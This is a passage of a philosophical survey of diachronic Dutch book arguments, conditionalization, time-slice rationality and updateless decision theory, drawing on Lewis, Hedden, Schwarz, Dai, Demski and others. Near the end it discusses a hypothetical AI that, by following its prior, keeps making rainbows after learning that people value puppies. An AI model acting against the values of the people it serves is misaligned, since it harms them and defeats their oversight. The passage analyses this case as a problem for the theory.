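The reply is a substantial concession. Lewis had argued that an exploitable person is at fault because she holds contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. A believer who cannot predict her response to E has a price for the conditional bet today but no settled price for tomorrow, so her prices do not yet contradict each other. Lewis needs a separate argument that she is irrational, and he does not give one in the handout. The charge of irrationality is plausible against his superhuman subject, but much less so against a juror who cannot say, before a witness testifies, exactly how much each possible answer would change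 her opinion.

Skyrms, who had done most to strengthen Lewis's theorem, wrote in 1993 that the proof applies within "a very special epistemic model", in which the believer has a rule and everyone knows what it is. He added that the proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule". He agreed with Levi that conditionalizing need not be the only legitimate way to change one's mind, and other situations may call for other models.

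Richard Pettigrew has found that the Dutch book argument can fail even against believers who have an updating rule. The standard arguments for conditionalization assume that a rule assigns exactly one new set of credences to each possible piece of evidence. Suppose instead that a believer's rule permits her to adopt a credence of either 0.6 or 0.9 on learning E, and that she will conditionalize if E is false. Conditionalization requires 0.8 on learning E, which her rule never permits, but no bettor can make a Dutch book against her, even if he knows the rule.

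This is because 0.8 is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.9. The bettor cannot rule out that she is conditionalizing on E together with a further fact, which would make P less likely if it turned out one way and more likely if it turned out the other. The same defense works for almost any response to evidence, since someone who has gone to 0.6 can say that her rule would also have allowed 0.9. Pettigrew concludes that, once rules may permit several responses, the betting argument requires only that a person's actual update make her certain of what she has learned.

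An argument from expected gains can do better. Suppose that after learning E, the believer will have a chance to sell a ticket on P for $0.70. If her credence in P is then 0.6, she will sell. By her present credences, the ticket is worth $0.80 if E is true, so she now regards that sale as a mistake and would do better to plan to conditionalize. But this assumes that her moving to 0.6 is no evidence about P. If she thinks she would move there only when P was less likely, the sale may be sensible. Pettigrew finds that the argument counts against the permissive rule if one averages over the responses the rule allows, but not if one treats her response as a further fact about the world, on which she could have had credences all along.

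### The case for judging each moment separately

A more radical objection is that a person's past beliefs do not themselves constrain what she ought to believe now. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that what a person ought to believe at a given time depends only on her mental state at that time. For this purpose, her relation to her past self is the same as her relation to other people.

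This view seems wrong when applied to a physicist who favors one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch. He seems irrational, but a conference where different physicists hold the same three views does not. Hedden replies that the physicists at the conference may disagree because they have different evidence. The fickle physicist has the same evidence all day, so at most one of his opinions can be rational given that evidence.

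Hedden's case against conditionalization begins with personal identity. He imagines a teleporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the traveler. Conditionalization ties the Los Angeles duplicate's credences to the traveler's only if they are the same person. Hedden thinks this dependence on identity is absurd, because the duplicate can read a newspaper and work out what to believe about the news without first solving the problem of personal identity.

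His other case, from Frank Arntzenius, involves a journey to Shangri La. The city's guardians toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the traveler goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of them. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and as she enters the city the guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. Suppose she goes by the mountains. She is certain of her route while traveling, but once she arrives she would have the same memories whichever way she had come, so Hedden thinks her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. Conditionalization requires her to remain certain, because she has learned nothing new that bears on her route. Ordinary forgetting raises the same difficulty. Someone who is certain today that she had cereal for breakfast will have no memory of it in ten years, but conditionalization requires her to stay certain.

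Hedden dismisses Lewis's bets by comparing them to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had betrayed. This can happen even if both are rational. Similarly, today's believer accepts a trade that looks good by her credences, tomorrow's believer does the same by hers, and together they lose money. Hedden says that calling this irrational requires assuming that a person has to coordinate with her later self in a way that two prisoners do not, which is the point in dispute.

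The comparison counts more against the claim that a person must actually conditionalize than against the claim that she must plan to. Lewis's believer already has her plan on the first day, and Teller had concluded only that such a plan was at fault. Hedden allows that someone who shares his general view could accept that it might be irrational at any moment to be disposed to abandon one's credences for others, even if it is not irrational to have abandoned them.

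Hedden prefers a stronger replacement. He holds that each body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. On his view, there is a single ideal set of starting credences, and a person should have the credences it gives conditional on all the evidence she has now. If she only gains evidence, she will change her beliefs just as conditionalization requires. If she loses some, her credences will change to fit the evidence that remains, which gives the result Hedden wants in Shangri La. The drawback is that the view requires a uniquely correct set of starting credences. Hedden admits that every attempt to identify it by a short list of formal principles has failed, and he relies on less formal considerations, such as simplicity and explanatory power, to narrow the choice.

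### When evidence gets worse

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) defends the opposite view, that a rational person should sometimes keep a belief that her present evidence no longer supports. In *Dynamic rationality*, a blog post about the same work, he writes that most philosophers don't seem to believe there are norms linking past beliefs to present ones, a view he finds very hard to accept. If a person's evidence were only her present sensory input, she would have to suspend most of her beliefs about her surroundings every time she closed her eyes. Those who reject such norms must have a richer notion of evidence in mind, but he complains that they rarely explain it.

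In one of his cases, a woman sets up a machine that will make a perfect copy of her and the room she is sitting in. By Saturday the copy exists, with the same experiences and apparent memories as the original. If the woman has no other evidence, she cannot tell which of the two she is. The copy never went to school, so if the woman proportions her beliefs to her evidence, she should be only about 50 percent confident that she ever went to school.

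A bettor can use that change of mind to make her lose money. On Monday he sells her, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if she once went to school. On Saturday he offers her $0.60 to return it. She now values the ticket at about $0.50, so she accepts and loses $0.30. He does not need to know which woman is the original, because he can make the copy the same offer. He may not make a profit, but Schwarz's argument requires only that she loses.

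Lewis's theorem does not cover this case. The woman is uncertain about who she is, and Schwarz notes that conditionalization does not handle such uncertainty well. He relies instead on the broader principle that one should not revise a belief in response to information one rationally regarded as irrelevant to it beforehand. On Monday she knew that the copy would exist by Saturday, and this gave her no reason to doubt that she had been to school.

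Hedden could answer that Monday's woman and Saturday's woman are again like two prisoners, but that does not help with another of Schwarz's cases, which involves no bets. A woman finds a lump in her neck and is terrified it is cancer. She has 100 copies of herself made, each with a harmless cyst. Once they exist, she is probably one of the copies, given her evidence, so she becomes about 99 percent confident that her lump is harmless. Nobody should be able to reason her way out of a medical worry like this, and a rule that lets her do so lacks what people value in following the evidence.

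One way to avoid these results is to count real memories as evidence but not false ones. The original woman remembers going to school, while the copy only seems to remember it. Schwarz gives another case to block this reply. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. On Monday the believer looks in the red chest, and on Tuesday in the green one. If she sees the treasure on either day, someone puts her overnight into the state she would have been in if she had found the chest empty.

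If the treasure is in the blue chest, then by Wednesday she has two real memories of empty chests and should be sure the treasure is there. If it is in the red chest, her only real memory is of the empty green one, so blue and red are equally likely. If it is in the green chest, blue and green are equally likely. Her credence in blue therefore rises from 1/3 to at least 1/2 wherever the treasure is. On Sunday a bettor could sell her a $4 ticket that pays $6 unless the treasure is in the blue chest. On Wednesday she would sell it back for $3 or less.

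Schwarz thinks the worries behind Hedden's view rest on a misunderstanding of conditionalization. On his view, conditionalization describes how a state of belief should develop as evidence comes in, and the earlier state matters because the process starts from it. For example, if someone watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out, she should think that one is left, which she can do only by carrying forward what she learned a moment ago. The misunderstanding is to treat conditionalization as advice to a person who wakes up, wonders what to believe, and is told to look up her old credences, which she may not have access to and has no special reason to trust.

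A defender of Hedden's view can say that this depends on whether she remembers the two apples, and that forgetting is not irrational. Schwarz replies that an ideally rational person would never forget, just as she would never need to work through a mathematical problem. Ordinary people have limited memories and may do well to discard what they are unlikely to need. Like Lewis, he addresses his strictest rule to an ideal believer and allows that other people may need different advice. This answers the example of the forgotten breakfast only for readers who accept a standard of rationality that nobody can meet.

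Shangri La is a harder case, because its guardians can rewrite even a perfect memory. Schwarz says of the three chests case that a believer who knows her memory may be overwritten should prepare by updating as if she were learning nothing, so that on Wednesday she still gives each chest a credence of 1/3. The same reasoning seems to leave the traveler with a credence of 0.5 when she enters the city. Hedden recommends the same credence, but here it would come from a rule about how her beliefs should develop over the whole journey.

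## Updateless decision theory and acting without updating, 2009 to 2026

Lewis, Hedden and Schwarz disagree about what a person should believe after receiving evidence, but none of them questions whether she should then act on those beliefs. Supporters of updateless decision theory (UDT) instead hold that she should follow the policy (a mapping from possible observations to acts) that looks best by her prior credences, even if her observations have since made the act it prescribes look bad.

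Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, developed updateless decision theory from 2009 onward. They were responding partly to *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posted there in March 2009. In the puzzle, Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

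By then, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Before the toss, however, someone who would pay has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, an average gain of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while someone who would refuse gains nothing. Nesov notes that an agent who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. This agent had no chance to do so, and Nesov asks whether she should pay anyway.

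A commenter objected that some other predictor might reward people for refusing to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet either Omega or, with probability p, a rival that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Before she meets either, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A supporter of UDT cannot ignore the rival once Omega has appeared, because that would rely on updating.

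### An algorithm that does not update

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code, represents each way the world might be as a computer program, and assigns each program a fixed probability. When the AI receives an input, it considers each output it could give, estimates how all the programs would run if it gave that output, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

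Dai's AI keeps its original probabilities for programs when it receives an input. A Bayesian would set the probability of every program that conflicts with the input to zero and rescale the rest before choosing an action. This difference usually doesn't affect the choice, because a world in which the AI never receives that input runs the same way whatever the AI would have done with it.

Counterfactual mugging is an exception. Dai gives the AI $100 to start with. If it would pay when asked, it ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 either way. So it pays, provided that choosing to pay makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment.

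Dai leaves estimating that connection to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem. The problem is still contested. In October 2026, jessicata argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the question of what would follow if a fixed computation returned an output other than its actual one is not well posed. The post is about functional decision theory (FDT), a related proposal from 2017, and explicitly sets UDT aside. But UDT also needs a way to work out what else would be different if the agent chose differently.

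In Dai's first version, the agent chose its response to each input separately. Dai revised this in 2010 because such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it sees how a coin landed and must choose between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would make the same choice for heads and tails. If it sees heads and expects that it would have chosen $10 for tails, then $10 is its best choice for heads too. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once will choose $20 for both.

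An agent who chooses the best policy will still refuse to pay Omega if she takes it as given that the coin landed tails. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states formally that, to act as she would ideally have committed herself to act, an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on what she has observed.

### When updating makes no difference

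Dai's second example shows that an agent who never updates can still learn from experience. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. The AI must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn.

The AI looks for the function from past draws to predictions that earns the best average score over every possible order of the balls. The best function gives the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. This is 1/2 before any draw, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two reds, and 3/7 if a white ball comes next. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by conditionalizing after each draw. Dai notes that the AI could approximate them by trying many random functions and keeping the one with the best average score.

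The two methods agree because each prediction affects the score only when the draws that prompt it actually occur. The same holds in general. Let E1, E2 and so on be the possible pieces of evidence, and let a policy assign the act a1 to E1, a2 to E2 and so on. If the payoff under each piece of evidence depends only on the act chosen under that evidence, the policy's expected value is

M(E1) × V(a1 given E1) + M(E2) × V(a2 given E2) + …

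where V(a1 given E1) is the expected payoff of a1 by the agent's credences conditional on E1. Each act appears in only one term, so the best policy contains the best act for each piece of evidence, considered separately. An agent who conditionalizes on E1 and then does what looks best will choose the same a1. The factor M(E1) is positive and the same for every act, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

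Omega breaks this condition, since the agent's payoff on heads depends on what she would do on tails. The derivation also assumes that the policy does not affect which evidence arrives. That assumption fails in Transparent Newcomb, a puzzle Abram Demski discusses in *Coherent Care*. A predictor fills a large transparent box with money only for agents who would leave a small box of money behind even if they saw the large one was empty. An agent who sees an empty large box can gain only by taking the small one, but agents with a policy of leaving the small box find the large one full.

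The same problem can arise without a superhuman predictor. In a card game that Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. When her card is low, she could lose nothing by showing it. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for hiding every card.

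Dai's post does not mention Lewis, but the derivation explains why Lewis's bets do not trap a UDT agent. In the running example, M(E) is 0.5 and M(P and E) is 0.4. If E turns out to be true, the bettor will offer $0.60 for a $1 ticket on P. By the agent's prior credences, a policy of selling has an expected value of 0.5 × $0.60 − 0.4 × $1 = −$0.10, so she won't sell. Her minimum price is $0.80, the same as if she had conditionalized.

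The bettor resembles Omega in one respect, since he designs his offers around how he expects her to respond to E. But once the offers are fixed, what she would do on learning E doesn't affect her payoff if E is false. No other set of bets could guarantee her a loss either. A policy that loses money in every case has a negative expected value by her prior, and refusing every trade has a value of zero, so she will never choose the losing policy if she is free to refuse.

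UDT is therefore compatible with conditionalization as a rule for credences. A UDT agent who has seen the coin land tails will pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, as someone certain of tails should. She differs from a conditionalizer only in that she also gives Omega $100.

### Paying to be bound

An agent who updates will refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails. If she hears of the game before the toss, she knows she would refuse and would pay a good deal to prevent it. Suppose a third party charges $50 for the contract Nesov describes, under which refusing would cost her $1,000.

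| Agent | Tails | Heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows UDT and pays Omega | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Updates, buys the contract and pays Omega | −$150 | +$9,950 | +$4,900 |
| Updates and refuses Omega | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent who buys the contract ends up $50 worse off than the UDT agent however the coin lands. As in Lewis's argument, someone has profited from the difference between what she wants now and what she will want later. But she comes out $9,950 ahead if the coin lands heads, so this is not a Dutch book, and by her own estimate she paid $50 for something worth $4,950.

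The agent who refuses does not suffer a sure loss either. She does worse than the UDT agent on heads but $100 better on tails, so the case against her has to rely on an average over both outcomes, even though she knows which one occurred by the time she refuses. Lewis did not need to average over outcomes, because his believer never came out ahead.

A bettor could try to guarantee that the agent loses money by selling her the contract for $50 and then, if the coin lands tails, offering to cancel it for another $50. She would accept, since otherwise she would have to pay Omega $100. Omega would foresee this and give her nothing on heads, so she would lose $100 on tails and $50 on heads. This works only if she does not expect the second offer. If she does, she knows that the contract won't bind her, so she can decline to buy it and lose nothing. Skyrms's reply to Maher, that a persistent bettor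 would still profit from her later, does not apply because she would have no contract to cancel.

### What economists would say she gives up

In counterfactual mugging, two requirements conflict, which economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best beforehand still be preferred when the time comes to carry it out. Consequentialism, in the economists' sense, requires that preferences after an observation ignore what would have happened had the observation been different. A UDT agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, since on tails she pays because of what Omega would have done on heads. An agent who updates and refuses to pay keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency.

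In ordinary problems nobody has to choose between them. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, notes that both are compatible with maximizing expected utility and updating by Bayes's rule. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proves how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are connected. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating".

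They also describe a conflict between the two requirements without a predictor. An urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". In each case they prefer the bet whose odds they know. Now suppose they choose between black and red only after hearing whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it isn't, both cases leave them with the same choice. A person who ignores what yellow would have paid must pick the same color both times, which goes against one of her two original preferences. To follow both, she has to let her choice depend on a payment she can no longer receive.

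Hanany and Klibanoff devise updating rules that allow this. However, their formal axiom of dynamic consistency compares only plans that pay the same if the evidence does not arrive. It does not cover the choice between paying Omega and refusing, because only the plan to pay brings $10,000 on heads. A conditionalizer who refuses Omega therefore satisfies the axiom. She violates only the broader requirement that she still want to carry out whichever plan she judged best before the toss, and the economists' results do not show that rationality demands this of her.

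### Whether the earlier self has any authority

Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's time-slice rationality to reject UDT, diachronic Dutch book arguments and dynamic consistency. In DiGiovanni's view, the agent who sees the boxes in Transparent Newcomb and the agent who planned beforehand are two decision-makers with different evidence. The earlier agent should bind the later one if she can, but merely intending that her later self leave some money behind doesn't bind that later self, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

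A supporter of UDT can answer that both selves want the same thing and a policy of leaving the small box earns the most money. DiGiovanni replies that the policy earns the most only as estimated by someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes. The later self does know, so telling her to use that estimate assumes that updatelessness is correct.

The two sides also disagree about a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that she would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay, and asks why she shouldn't simply pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the hitchhiker's mother, who values her child's survival just as much, doesn't burn $5 when the driver demands it after the rescue. The child is already safe, so burning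 the money wouldn't help.

DiGiovanni allows that it might be worth convincing oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational, but people may overestimate how strongly their intentions bind them. Someone who could still have decided otherwise was never really committed, and may suffer the disadvantages of a commitment without getting its benefits.

One can reject UDT without going as far as DiGiovanni. Lewis objected that his believer has two prices for the same transaction, but the agent who refuses to pay Omega need not have two prices for anything. Before the toss, she values being someone who would pay, but she can already agree that the payment itself will gain her nothing once the coin has landed tails and Omega has made its prediction.

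*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to reconcile the two sides by treating updatelessness as a general promise to oneself rather than a theory of rational choice. The post tests the idea on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one contains a live bomb if a predictor predicted that she would take the right box, and is otherwise empty. She can see the bomb in the left box, and the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times.

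Beforehand, a policy of taking the left box looks excellent, because it almost certainly saves her the cleaning and carries only a minuscule risk of burning to death. If she keeps to that policy now, she burns to death to avoid cleaning. The post's answer is that she would be keeping a promise that was worth making, though the act itself may be irrational. This makes her behavior easier to understand, but it also concedes much of what critics of UDT say about the act.

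Demski does not accept this division between theories of policies and theories of acts. In *Coherent Care*, he proposes to judge a decision procedure by how well it does on average when put into a problem, and UDT does best by that standard. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set some of them against others. DiGiovanni would deny that an agent's decisions at different times are unified in this way. The average also includes outcomes that the agent may already have ruled out, so someone who asks only what to do now need not accept Demski's standard.

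### Being tied to a bad prior

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth objects that UDT takes a reasonable demand for consistency too far. Wyeth thinks Dutch book arguments and Bayesian updating serve that demand well, and expects that Bayesians with reasonable priors will eventually agree. But a UDT agent honors every commitment that an earlier self would have made, and it isn't clear how early that self should be. In the strongest version, the agent honors commitments that would have looked good before it existed or knew anything about the universe. Dai's version also extends to mathematics, so an agent might follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation, and Wyeth "would not build a robot that way."

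The urn example limits this objection, since a UDT agent responds to evidence normally when its payoff in each possible world depends only on what it does there. Problems can arise when payoffs also depend on what it would do in other worlds. Demski, who defends UDT elsewhere, gives an example in *In defense of open minded UDT*, in which an agent's prior includes a world of lizards who reward it for such behavior. Suppose the lizard world has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the lizards will pay $1 million if the agent would burn $100 in an ordinary world. Under the prior, burning the money has an expected gain of $1,000 and an expected cost of $99.90. A UDT agent will therefore burn the money even after it sees that it is in an ordinary world, while an agent that conditionalizes will rule out the lizard world and keep the money.

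Dai replied that bad priors cause trouble for every Bayesian theory. Someone who starts out confident that God will reward her after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all her life, and conditionalizing won't help her. A reasonable prior would give such gods very little probability. Demski accepted the comparison but thought UDT has the worse problem, because it faces the lizards as well as the gods. Another commenter suggested that worlds punishing an act might balance worlds rewarding it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out.

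In a second example from the same discussion, an AI is unsure what people value. It gives equal credence to a world where only rainbows matter and one where only puppies do, and it will find out which world it is in. Filling the rainbow world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling the puppy world with puppies is worth 90. If each hypothesis counts only what happens in its own world, making whatever turns out to matter is worth 95 on average and making rainbows regardless is worth 50, so UDT sensibly chooses the first policy.

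Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would make in the other world matters just as much. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if rainbows matter and 0 if puppies do, an average of 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so the UDT agent makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies. Critics in the discussion doubted that such hypotheses make sense. Demski answered that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which an agent may be unable to rule out without learning.

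Some supporters respond that an updating agent would make itself updateless if it could, so its designers might as well build it that way. This argument is stronger if UDT agents would then keep their decision theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents following several versions of UDT would do this. But an agent that stops updating today can keep everything it has learned so far, and has no obvious reason to return to the beliefs it started with. Wyeth suggests an agent of this kind, which would use all its current knowledge to decide which commitments to make. It could still go wrong if it could rewrite itself as soon as it was created, when it would know almost nothing.
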